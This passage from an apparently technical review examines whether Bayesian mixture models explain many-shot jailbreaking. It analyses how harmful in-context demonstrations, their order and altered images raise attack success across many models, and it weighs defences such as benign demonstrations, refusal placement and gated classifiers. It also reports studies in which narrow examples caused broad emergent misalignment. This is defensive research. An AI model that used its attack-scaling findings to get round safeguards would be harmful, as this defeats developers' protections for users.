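Widespread use has the same effect as a persistent attacker. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of requests with the billions that deployed models process every day. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is then one a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. If each query came with four demonstrations, each with evidence of 2, the expected number could rise to about 3,000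 a day, although the risk for each query would still be below the 1% limit.

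## Do language models update as the mixture picture assumes?

The safe numbers of demonstrations derived above depend on three assumptions. The first is that the model is a mixture of a harmful and a safe component that stay the same however long the prompt gets. The second is that the model reweights these components by Bayes' rule. The third is that demonstrations change only the weights, so each component answers a request as it would have without the demonstrations.

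Bayes' rule is the least risky of these assumptions. The formula for w came from the definition of conditional probability, so the reweighting follows once we write a model as a mixture over whole texts. Writing it that way assumes nothing about the model either, because we can split any model in many ways. Suppose eight demonstrations raise a model's expected harm from 1% to 60%. We could use two fixed components, one that always gives harmful answers and one that never does, and say that w rose from 1% to 60%. Or we could use the earlier split into two identical copies and give the "harmful" copy a weight of one in a million. That weight then never changes, and the expected harm of the "safe" copy rises from 1% to 60%. Both descriptions can give every text the same probability, so no measurement of the model's output could tell them apart. In the second, we can keep w below any ceiling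 by choosing a small enough starting weight, and this puts no limit on harm.

The substantive claim is therefore that some split gives components that are stable, meaning that demonstrations don't change how they answer, and well separated, meaning that one is much more harmful than the other. Experiments on whether models are "Bayesian" mostly test stability.

### How a safe component can become harmful

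Even an ideal Bayesian predictor can violate the assumption that examples change only the mixture weights. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) models each component as a group of related tasks instead of a single task. Examples then reweight the components and also shift each component towards the tasks within it that best fit the examples.

As a safety example, suppose the safe component contains two kinds of writer. Strict writers make up 99% of it and have an expected harm of 0.5%. Lenient writers make up the other 1% and have an expected harm of 50%. The harmful component always complies, and λ is one in a million. Compared with a strict writer, a lenient writer is 100 times as likely to produce a harmful demonstration, and the harmful component is 200 times as likely.

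| Harmful demonstrations | Posterior weight w | Lenient share of the safe component | Model's expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 99% | 50% |

After two demonstrations, w is still far below a 1% limit, but half of the model's answers are harmful. Moving the lenient writers into the harmful component would make the safe component stable, but it would also raise λ from one in a million to about 1%. There may be no split that has both a tiny prior weight and a stable safe component.

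### Tests with coins and patients

If both components answer each request without regard to earlier demonstrations, and the requests are independent, the order of the demonstrations cannot matter. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, under mild conditions, a model's distribution over sequences is exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of components that each produce independent draws. The mixture may have infinitely many components, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than the two-component picture, and a model that violates it also violates the two-component picture with fixed answers.

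Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Suppose a model has read 50 coin flips and gives heads a 60% chance on flip 51. If the model then generates flips 51 to 74 itself, many times over, the martingale property requires its predictions for flip 75 to average 60%, because it has received no new information. If the average drifts to 66%, no mixture of fixed coins can reproduce the model's predictions.

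Falck and colleagues ran this kind of check on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier, and compared the results with the 95% range for a true Bayesian predictor. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range; GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 generated flips, more models fell outside it. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test written in ordinary language, which used 80 patient records where 70% of patients with a symptom had a disease, compared with 30% of those without the symptom. The researchers conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, though they acknowledge that their data sets are small and artificial. They kept the generated sequences short because a small chance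 of error at each step adds up over a long sequence.

These failures contradict the independence that Wei and colleagues assume. They don't contradict the main theorem of Wolf and colleagues, which doesn't need it.

Later work finds drift in more ordinary tasks, but at a different point in the sequence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Starting the prompt with five answers sampled separately from the model removed most of the drift. The researchers note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. If harmful demonstrations behave similarly, a model would be least predictable over the first few, and a developer who wants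 to allow four needs the theory to hold in that range.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found more support for the Bayesian account in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. The models they tested started out biased towards heads but then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In one test, they showed models 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, then 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. Standard Bayesian updating, which weights all flips equally, did not fit the models' predictions. A version that slightly discounts older evidence at every step fitted them much better, in some cases almost perfectly.

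A discount like this could matter a lot for safety because, in Gupta and colleagues' formula, it also shrinks the prior. Suppose the same rule applied to the log-odds of the harmful component, so that each demonstration multiplied the existing log-odds by 0.9 before adding its own evidence. If λ is one in a million and each demonstration adds 2 to the log-odds, four demonstrations raise w to 10%, compared with 0.3% under ordinary updating. The evidence from refusals at the start of the prompt would shrink in the same way.

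In other tests, models have updated both too little and too much. Over 100 coin flips, the smaller models in *BayesBench* (2026) often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently became overconfident. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' changes of belief during games with the log-likelihood ratios of the moves they observed. The models were approximately Bayesian at first but became less so as the games went on.

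### What order effects cost

Reordering the examples is a more direct test, since order can't affect fixed components. *Order Matters* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that changing only the order of the examples could move GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Newer models also show order effects. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant over three rounds of evidence. Their probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and order still affected their judgments when the prompt told them to use Bayesian updating.

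Order effects are not inevitable. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Shuffling the earlier trials 50 times barely changed the predictions when the order of those trials carried no information. Shuffling did change them, as it should, when each trial depended on the previous answer.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact Bayesian updating fails and measure how much worse the models predict as a result. They score a model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If a Bayesian predictor generates the data, the model's expected extra loss at each step equals the KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction to the model's. After 256 binary symbols, this divergence was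 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. The researchers had first mixed a 50–50 guess, with 1% weight, into each model's prediction to rule out probabilities of zero.

They also traced much of the order effect to the numbers that mark each token's position. When they restarted the numbering in each example, the variance due to order fell about 21-fold, though the loss rose slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they put eight examples before each of 1,200 questions in 16 random orders. Across orders, the probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points on average. The averaged predictions were wrong on 359 questions, and 319 of those were wrong in every order.

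A low average loss is good evidence that a model predicts coin flips or exam answers well, but weak evidence about rare harm. An error of 0.020 bits is 0.014 in natural-log units. If the mixture predicts an expected harm of 0.01%, the coin form of the KL inequality allows a model with that much error to have an expected harm of 1.4%, about 140 times as much. The model would still look almost perfectly Bayesian by this measure.

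### Zhang and colleagues' evidence for two components

Zhang and colleagues test the mixture on jailbreaks of models that accept images. If k demonstrations include a share r of harmful ones, with average evidence a for the harmful component, and the benign ones have average evidence b against it, the log-odds in their model change by

k × [r × a − (1 − r) × b]

They then subtract the correction for similar demonstrations described earlier.

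To check that two components are the right number, they collected hidden states, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text, from responses of Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of demonstrations. They compressed these into fewer dimensions and fitted one to four bell-shaped clusters. To compare the fits they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

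Lower is better, and the first term penalises complexity. Two clusters scored 96,813, against 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four.

Two clusters clearly beat one, but their win over three depends on the size of the penalty that BIC adds for each cluster. If the fitting procedure found the best fit each time, adding a fourth cluster cannot have made the fit worse, so the rise of 4,613 in BIC between three and four clusters means that the penalty per cluster is at least 4,613. Going from two to three raised BIC by only 3,510, so the third cluster improved the fit by at least 1,100 on the same scale, but the penalty outweighed the improvement. The penalty depends on the number of dimensions kept and the number of responses, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. With fewer dimensions or simpler cluster shapes, three clusters might have won.

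The clusters, however many there are, do not show that the model reweights components. The researchers deliberately varied the demonstrations, and two very different kinds of prompt can produce two clusters in almost any network. Differences between the responses could also produce clusters, since a refusal and a detailed answer are very different texts. A better test would hold the prompt fixed, sample many responses and then add demonstrations one at a time. If the mixture picture is right, both clusters should stay in place while responses move from one to the other in the proportions that Bayes' rule predicts. If the clusters move, the demonstrations are changing the components.

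It also matters when the hidden state is measured. Before the answer begins, a model that averages over two components needs only the weight w, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so its hidden state should move gradually as demonstrations accumulate. Sharp clusters at that point would look more like switching between the components than averaging over them.

### Scaling tests and the gated defence

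Zhang and colleagues also measured attack success on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. By default, they used eight harmful demonstrations from four categories of harm, with images or text altered to weaken the model's safeguards. Success rose with the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of the prompt, the strength of the alterations and the variety of harms. The next table gives the results for altered images and the change in log-odds from the row above.

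| Harmful demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-8B | Change in log-odds | GPT-5.4 | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26% | | 16% | |
| 4 | 49% | +1.00 | 34% | +0.99 |
| 8 | 58% | +0.34 | 44% | +0.46 |
| 12 | 65% | +0.31 | 52% | +0.31 |

If success followed w and every demonstration provided the same amount of evidence, the changes would be equal. Instead, the first four demonstrations have two to three times the effect of the next four. Averaging over requests that start at different odds could explain some of this, and so could redundancy. But the redundancy correction doesn't fit either if the average loss per pair is constant. The number of pairs grows from 6 among four demonstrations to 28 among eight and 66 among twelve. When fitted to the first three rows for Qwen3-VL-8B, the formula predicts that success will fall to 50% at twelve demonstrations, but the measured rate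 was 65%.

The results for mixed prompts fit the theory better. With two harmful and six benign demonstrations, the image attack on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 27% of the time, about the same as with no demonstrations, so the two kinds of evidence roughly cancelled. The test of strength is harder to interpret because the researchers altered the target request by the same procedure as the demonstrations, so stronger alterations may have added evidence to the request itself.

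Zhang and colleagues also spread the same demonstrations over several turns of a conversation. If the mixture's components were fixed, this wouldn't change the result, and they conclude that the timing of the evidence doesn't matter. The overall pattern was similar, but with eight demonstrations and altered images, success fell from 58% to 52% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68% to 59% on the 2-billion-parameter version.

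Their defence uses benign demonstrations as counter-evidence. A small classifier scores how risky each input looks. The defence passes low-risk inputs to the model unchanged, refuses high-risk ones, and inserts benign demonstrations just before the target request in the rest. The researchers added the classifier because putting eight benign demonstrations in every prompt made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, one model's score fell from 79.0 to 75.6. If demonstrations changed only the balance between a safe and a harmful component, and both components answered harmless maths questions equally well, the score shouldn't have fallen.

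On Qwen3-VL-8B, the full defence reduced the success of image attacks from 58% to 26%, while the average score on ordinary tasks fell only from 72.1 to 71.5. Wei and colleagues' defence with fixed demonstrations left success at 43%. Success was 47% with only the gate's refusals and 35% with only the inserted demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone achieved most of the reduction. An attacker who also tried to fool the classifier raised success to 47%, and training the classifier against such attacks lowered it to 41%. The results support using benign demonstrations in practice, but they don't show why the demonstrations work, since refusals just before the request would also protect a model that simply imitated its most recent examples.

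### What an approximate mixture would have to predict

Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that a theory doesn't have to be exactly true to be useful. Bigelow and colleagues have the strongest evidence for this. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and sometimes added a vector to the model's activations to push it towards or away from the persona. They treated the answers as evidence and the vector as a change to the prior. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Bayesian formula accurately predicted when examples would bring back a behaviour that models had been trained to suppress.

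To get this accuracy, Bigelow and colleagues had to let the total evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, k, in proportion to k raised to a power below 1. If the power were one half, 100 examples would provide ten times the evidence of one. A developer could still use such a formula, but could not calculate the total by multiplying a constant amount of evidence per example by k.

Zhang and colleagues also made predictions for new prompts by fitting an S-shaped curve to some of their measurements. The curve used the number, share, strength and variety of the harmful demonstrations, and it predicted the remaining measurements with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. But it contains no redundancy correction, and most theories in which these factors increase harm would predict something similar. The success rates in their scaling tests also lay between about 11% and 75%,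 where an S-shaped curve is fairly close to a straight line, but the safe numbers of demonstrations derived above depend on behaviour when w is between one in a million and 1%.

We can work out how accurate the approximation would have to be. Suppose the model's answers are always within a total variation distance η of those the mixture predicts. The approximation error then adds directly to the limit on expected harm:

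R_P(p) ≤ R_S(p) + w + η

For a limit of 1%, η alone must be below 1%. A low average error isn't enough, because an attacker will look for the prompts where the mixture most underestimates the harm. The theory would therefore have to predict low rates of harm for new numbers, orders and combinations of demonstrations, including ones an attacker chose after seeing the predictions.

Another test follows from the martingale property. The model answers a series of requests, and the experimenter leaves its answers in the prompt and measures its expected harm on a final request. If the components are stable and the requests carry no evidence, the expected harm averaged over many runs must equal the expected harm for the final request alone, however long the series is. If the average rises, at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

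## Does harmful output rise with the number of demonstrations as predicted?

If every harmful demonstration provides the same amount of evidence, the log-odds of the harmful component should rise linearly with the number of demonstrations, and each refusal should lower them by a fixed amount, wherever it appears in the prompt. Experiments report attack success rates rather than the harmful component's probability w, but the two are equal if the harmful component always complies, the safe component always refuses and the scoring has no errors. We can then convert the success rates to log-odds and check whether each harmful demonstration adds the same amount.

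### Four models from 2023

Wei and colleagues attacked four models with up to 20 harmful demonstrations and averaged the results over three random sets. The table gives the success rates on AdvBench and, in brackets, the average change in log-odds per demonstration since the row above. A dash means they did not test that number of demonstrations, usually because the prompt would not fit in the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). A rate that rounds to 0% has no usable log-odds, so the change after it is missing.

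| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% (+2.15) | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% (+0.56) | 12% | 43% (+1.08) | 1% |
| 10 | 87% (+0.42) | 58% (+0.46) | 50% (+0.06) | 46% (+0.89) |
| 15 | 89% (+0.04) | – | 55% (+0.04) | 79% (+0.30) |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% (+0.03) |

For Vicuna, the first demonstration has about four times the effect of each of the next four. Rounding can't explain this difference, because even though a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, the first step would still be between 1.7 and 2.9, larger than each later step.

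The difference matters when choosing a safe number of demonstrations. A developer who averaged Vicuna's results over the first ten demonstrations would estimate the evidence at 0.65 per demonstration. Starting from a success rate of 1%, the straight line would then predict a rate below 5% for up to two demonstrations, but the measured rate was 8% after one.

GPT-4 fits the prediction better, at least at first. Its success rate was only 1% after five demonstrations but 46% after ten, so a test with few demonstrations can mislead. A straight line through the log-odds at those two points implies a success rate of about 0.01% with no demonstrations and 0.03% with one, both of which round to 0%. After ten demonstrations, GPT-4's log-odds rise much more slowly too.

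### Ceilings, scoring errors and averages

Some of the slowing could come from a ceiling on the success rate below 100%. The harmful component might answer some requests badly, or the scoring might miss some harmful answers. If Vicuna's ceiling is 90%, dividing each rate by 0.9 before converting it to log-odds changes the steps after the first demonstration to 0.58, 0.67 and 0.22. A ceiling just above 89% raises the last step to about 0.6. But the first step stays at about 2.2, because a ceiling hardly affects low rates. A ceiling doesn't fully explain Qwen's slowing either. Even with a ceiling of 55.5%, just above its highest rate, its steps fall from 1.3 per demonstration to 0.2.

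For AdvBench, Wei and colleagues searched the answers for refusal phrases, had a language model judge them, and settled disagreements by hand. For HarmBench, they used only the benchmark's own judging model. GPT-4's success rates on HarmBench were 11%, 11%, 12%, 32%, 55% and 65% for the same numbers of demonstrations. The first five demonstrations seem to have almost no effect, but this could be a floor. Perhaps the judge counts the answers to 11% of the requests as harmful whatever the prompt contains. If we leave those requests out, the steps after the fifth demonstration are 0.66, 0.23 and 0.09. A floor can hide the effect of early demonstrations, so it doesn't help explain why Vicuna's first demonstration had the strongest effect.

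A nearly full context window may also have flattened the curves. Arora and colleagues found that many models get worse near the end of the window and excluded the last 10% of it from their own analysis. Vicuna's window had room for only about 15 demonstrations.

The most serious rival explanation is averaging. Each demonstration might multiply the odds of success by the same factor for every request, while the requests start at very different odds. The easy ones would succeed first, and the average would then rise slowly until the hard ones begin to succeed too. Averaging can only make the steps smaller, so the true evidence per demonstration would have to be at least as large as Vicuna's first step of 2.15 in log odds. Five demonstrations would then multiply the odds by at least 47,000 or so. Vicuna still refused 55% of the requests at that point, so roughly half of the requests would have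 to start at odds below 1 in 47,000. Likewise, the 13% that it refused after ten demonstrations would mostly have started below 1 in 2 billion.

Such low odds seem unlikely for a model as easy to jailbreak as Vicuna, but we can't rule them out from average success rates. The difference matters to a developer because later demonstrations are weaker than the first only if the evidence really shrinks. If averaging produces the slowdown instead, every demonstration is as strong as the first, and the measured average of 0.4 or 0.5 badly understates how much a single request's odds can move. Tracking each request separately would show which explanation is right.

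The measured effect of demonstrations also depends on the choice of requests. Wei and colleagues took the requests in their demonstrations from AdvBench and tested on both AdvBench and HarmBench. Ten demonstrations raised the attack success rate against Vicuna to 87% on AdvBench but only to 60% on HarmBench, where it had started higher, at 19%.

### Power laws for hundreds of demonstrations

Longer context windows later made it possible to test hundreds of demonstrations in one prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. On several kinds of harmful request, Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answers after five demonstrations but gave them consistently after 256. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts in that test, about 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about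 malevolent personality traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful answers.

Instead of counting successes, Anil and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model gave to a particular harmful response. They took the negative logarithm, which is 0 for a certain response and grows as the response becomes less likely, and averaged it over many requests. With n demonstrations, the average followed a power law:

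average of −ln P(harmful response) = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, the exponent α sets how quickly the curve falls, and the curve never falls below K. When K is 0, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot.

For example, let C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The next table compares this power law with a straight line in log-odds that matches its probabilities after one and four demonstrations.

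| Harmful demonstrations | Power law | Constant evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 8% | over 99.99% |
| 64 | 29% | over 99.99% |
| 256 | 54% | over 99.99% |

Under the power law, every fourfold increase in the number of demonstrations halves the negative logarithm. The early demonstrations therefore account for most of the effect, as they did for Vicuna. Under constant evidence, the change is nearly complete after about ten demonstrations. If harmful output keeps rising over hundreds of demonstrations, the evidence from each one cannot be both constant and substantial, unless the slow rise comes from averaging over very different requests.

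Averaging logarithms can also understate risk. Suppose one request has a 90% chance of producing the harmful response and another has a chance of e^(−20). The average negative logarithm is about 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.004%, but the average chance of harm is 45%. A power law fitted to average logarithms can therefore show how a model changes with more demonstrations, but a developer can't calculate expected harm from it.

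Ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, made harmful answers less likely without demonstrations but did not reduce the exponent. Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless answers to attacks with up to ten demonstrations. This also made harmful answers less likely without demonstrations, but the exponent again barely changed, and the probability of harmful answers kept rising in tests with more demonstrations than in training.

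Such training protects more under the power law than under the mixture. In the power-law example, raising C from 10 to 12.3 makes the harmful response ten times less likely after one demonstration. The attacker then needs about 1.5 times as many demonstrations to reach any given probability, for example 97 instead of 64. In the mixture, a tenfold cut in λ adds a fixed number of demonstrations, only 1.4 with the evidence used in the table. Anil and colleagues accept that training might be enough for models with a limited context window, but they doubt that it is a lasting solution because another attack can lower the starting level again.

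Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of harm. The same kind of power law also described performance on tasks unrelated to safety, such as answering trivia questions. If one mechanism causes both patterns, it may be hard to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour from its prompt without making it worse at learning useful behaviour.

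### What a Bayesian curve looks like

A power law is not the only formula that fits such curves. Arora and colleagues derived one from Bayes' rule, treating the model as a mixture of possible tasks. For a single behaviour, the formula they use in practice reduces to two terms:

p(n) = w(n) × P⁺ + (1 − w(n)) × P⁻

logit(w(n)) = logit(ρ) + n × K × ln(P⁺ / P⁻)

Here p(n) is the probability of the demonstrated response after n examples. P⁺ is its probability under the task that the examples show, P⁻ is its probability under the alternative, and ρ is the prior weight of the task shown. K is an efficiency coefficient, the number of updates that one example counts as. It is unrelated to the K in the power law.

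The log-odds of w still rise linearly with the number of examples, so the underlying model is a two-component mixture. The curve for p differs because it runs from near P⁻ to P⁺ instead of from 0 to 1. Suppose P⁺ is 60%, P⁻ is 1%, ρ is 0.1% and K is 0.5, so that each example adds 2.05 to the log-odds of w.

| Examples | Weight w | Response probability p | Change in log-odds of p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
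| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% | |
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.5% | +0.32 |
| 2 | 5.7% | 4.3% | +1.13 |
| 3 | 32% | 20% | +1.69 |
| 4 | 78% | 47% | +1.29 |
| 5 | 97% | 58% | +0.43 |

All five examples provide equally strong evidence, though anyone who looked only at p would conclude that the third was five times as strong as the first.

The coefficient K also departs from Bayes' rule. In this example the likelihood ratio is 60, but with K = 0.5 the formula multiplies the odds by only 7.7. Arora and colleagues introduced K because an example consists of many tokens and some examples are more informative than others. K makes the formula more flexible, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the model follows Bayes' rule.

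They first tested the formula on small networks trained on artificial data from five sources, similar to the data Xie and colleagues had used. Four formulas fitted the full curves about equally well: the Bayesian one, the power law, a version of the power law with a finite starting value, and an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the number of examples. The Bayesian formula was best at predicting the last 95% of each curve from the first 5%, with an average error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law. But a Bayesian version with more free parameters did worst, with an error of 18%, so the advantage depends on how one restricts the formula.

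The four formulas had average errors of 16.0% to 16.8% on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, since other formulas fit equally well.

They also used the formula to study what safety training changes, comparing the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the version trained to follow instructions. In the fits, training lowered the prior weight of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the posterior weight still rose to its maximum in both versions. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training raises the starting level but does not change the exponent. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the prior weight is a parameter of a formula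 that fits no better than its rivals. A low rate of harm without examples can come from a small ρ or a small P⁻, and only the shape of the early part of the curve distinguishes the two.

In the artificial setting, the effect depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on one of the five sources shifted the prior weights sharply towards that source once there was enough training. Larger networks needed more training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, also changed how well the networks predicted text from each source, including the preferred one. After DPO, all four formulas fitted worse.

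### The position of a refusal

In Wei and colleagues' tests on Vicuna discussed earlier, the effect of a refusal varied with the number of harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues also tested refusals, placing them at the start of a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations. This lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, or by 0.3 in log-odds. A written warning before and after the prompt lowered the rate to 2%.

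Averaging over requests could account for some of these differences, but it can't explain why the same refusal would work better in a different place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of placement on Llama-3.1-8B with 32 harmful demonstrations in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*.

| Position of the refusal | Success on HarmBench | Success on AdvBench |
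| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the harmful demonstrations | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among them | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the target request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Moving the refusal from the start to the middle lowered the log-odds by 0.63 on HarmBench and 0.75 on AdvBench. If the components ignored earlier demonstrations, as Wei and colleagues' theorem assumes, the change would have been zero. The last row tests the theorem less directly, because the refusal comes between the target request and the model's answer, whereas the theorem's prompt ends with the request. The effect there is still very large, yet the model refused harmless requests almost as rarely as before and lost at most half a point on each test of ordinary ability.

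Chen and colleagues propose that reading harmful demonstrations has nearly the same effect on a model as a short round of training on them, an explanation of the attack that does not involve a mixture. They recorded the model's internal activations for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. The mixture would also produce a gradual shift as w rises, so this observation is not evidence for one theory over the other.

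Their formula divides the combined effect of N demonstrations by N, so if they all push equally in the same direction, a hundred have no more effect than one. It predicts a stronger attack from a longer prompt only if the step size grows with N. It also adds the effect of the refusal to that of the harmful demonstrations regardless of order, so it does not predict the results in the table either.

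Among the newer models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number of harmful demonstrations rose from 32 to 256, a change in log-odds of only 0.004 per demonstration. Llama-3.1-8B's rate peaked at 64 demonstrations, which could not happen if each demonstration added the same amount of positive evidence. With 256 demonstrations, the rates were 10.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The paper gives Llama's undefended baseline of 63.5% for 32 demonstrations in one place and for 64 in another.

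A model that responds weakly to demonstrations can still be easy to attack in other ways. On HarmBench, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.2% of requests after 32 demonstrations. When an automated attacker pursued the same goals over several turns of conversation, the rate was 89.3%.

### Harmless demonstrations are not always neutral

In the simplest version of the mixture, an example of help with a harmless request provides no evidence for either component, because both would give the same answer. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* tests this against two alternatives, that harmless and harmful examples count equally or that both matter but to different degrees. The researchers put up to 128 demonstrations before each of 1,404 harmful requests and tested each request with two random selections of examples.

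They first held the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied the harmful share. If only the total mattered, the compliance rate would stay the same. Instead, the rate rose clearly with the harmful share for Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rarely complied with any mix, and the differences between mixes were small, although several were statistically significant. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that harmful and non-harmful demonstrations are interchangeable.

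Next they held the harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the harmless ones, and fitted this formula to the results:

logit(compliance rate) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(harmful + 1) + b₂ × ln(harmless + 1)

The coefficient b₂ measures the effect of harmless demonstrations. The last column expresses it as the effect of adding 32 of them, which is easier to interpret.

| Model | b₂ | Odds of complying after 32 harmless demonstrations |
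| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 50% lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 46% lower |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 | no significant change |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.032 | 12% higher |

For Gemma and Llama, ordinary helpful exchanges act as evidence for the safe component. The researchers suggest that these models infer from the exchanges that the assistant is "helpful and harmless". For gpt-oss-20b, the exchanges have a slight opposite effect. No general theorem could determine the direction of the effect, so a developer would have to measure it for each model.

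The formula uses the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so it assumes that each added demonstration has less effect than the one before. The first harmless demonstration counts about 22 times as much as the 32nd. The study does not compare this formula with one in which every demonstration counts equally, so the fit is not separate evidence that the effects diminish.

Training can also change the sign. An early version of OLMo, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, became more likely to answer harmful requests after harmless examples (b₂ = +0.092). The effect disappeared after DPO and did not return with further reinforcement learning. In the early version, cooperation seems to have been a single trait that applied to harmless and harmful requests alike. The researchers had intermediate versions of only this one model, so other models may have reached their final behavior differently.

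The order of the demonstrations also mattered. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, three of the four models complied most often when the harmful ones came last. The gap between the highest and lowest compliance rates across orders was about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. In the tests behind the table, the harmless demonstrations always came first, so they might have had more influence if they had been closer to the request.

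Another test measured whether the models copied a fixed opening phrase from the responses in the demonstrations. Llama used a neutral phrase in 87% of its refusals. Gemma, when shown a phrase that signalled compliance, used it in 52% of its harmful answers and 0.1% of its refusals. A single weight that moves between safe and harmful behaviour can't describe both models, because Llama learned the format of the demonstrations even when it refused to comply.

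### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

The measurements so far count harmful answers to harmful requests, but demonstrations can also affect answers to ordinary questions. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect from examples in a prompt, without training, in models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families.

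An earlier version of *Emergent Misalignment Via In-context Learning* reports that, across three models, between 2% and 17% of answers were misaligned after 64 narrow examples, and up to 58% after 256. If the two highest figures come from the same model and data, the log-odds rose by only about 0.01 per demonstration between them. This is again far less than the evidence of 2 in the earlier worked examples, but it was enough to make more than half of the answers misaligned.

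The two-component mixture predicts this kind of spread if the harmful component is a writer who behaves badly on every subject, because evidence from one subject then raises the risk on all the others. But Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 answer requests about deception, whereas demonstrations from many other categories worked about as well as examples of deception. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that variety strengthens an attack. The mixture may need several harmful components for different kinds of misbehaviour. If so, a bound that tracks only one weight could miss a harm that the developer did not test.

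Betley and colleagues' experiments also show that the evidence an example provides about its writer depends on the stated reason for the example. When the training data presented equally insecure code as material for a security course, the code no longer suggested bad intentions, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear.

Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect of examples to a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow its context. The models misbehaved less when told to put safety first and more when told to follow the context. Larger models were typically more susceptible, as in the Claude 2.0 family. Explicit reasoning before the answer did not reliably prevent the misbehaviour.

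## Can a limit be enforced or measured instead of assumed?

Since testing can't establish an evidence ceiling, a developer may prefer to build a limit into the software that produces the answers, or to measure harm directly. Most available methods come from research on copyright, privacy and corrupted data, so they need some adaptation for harmful demonstrations.

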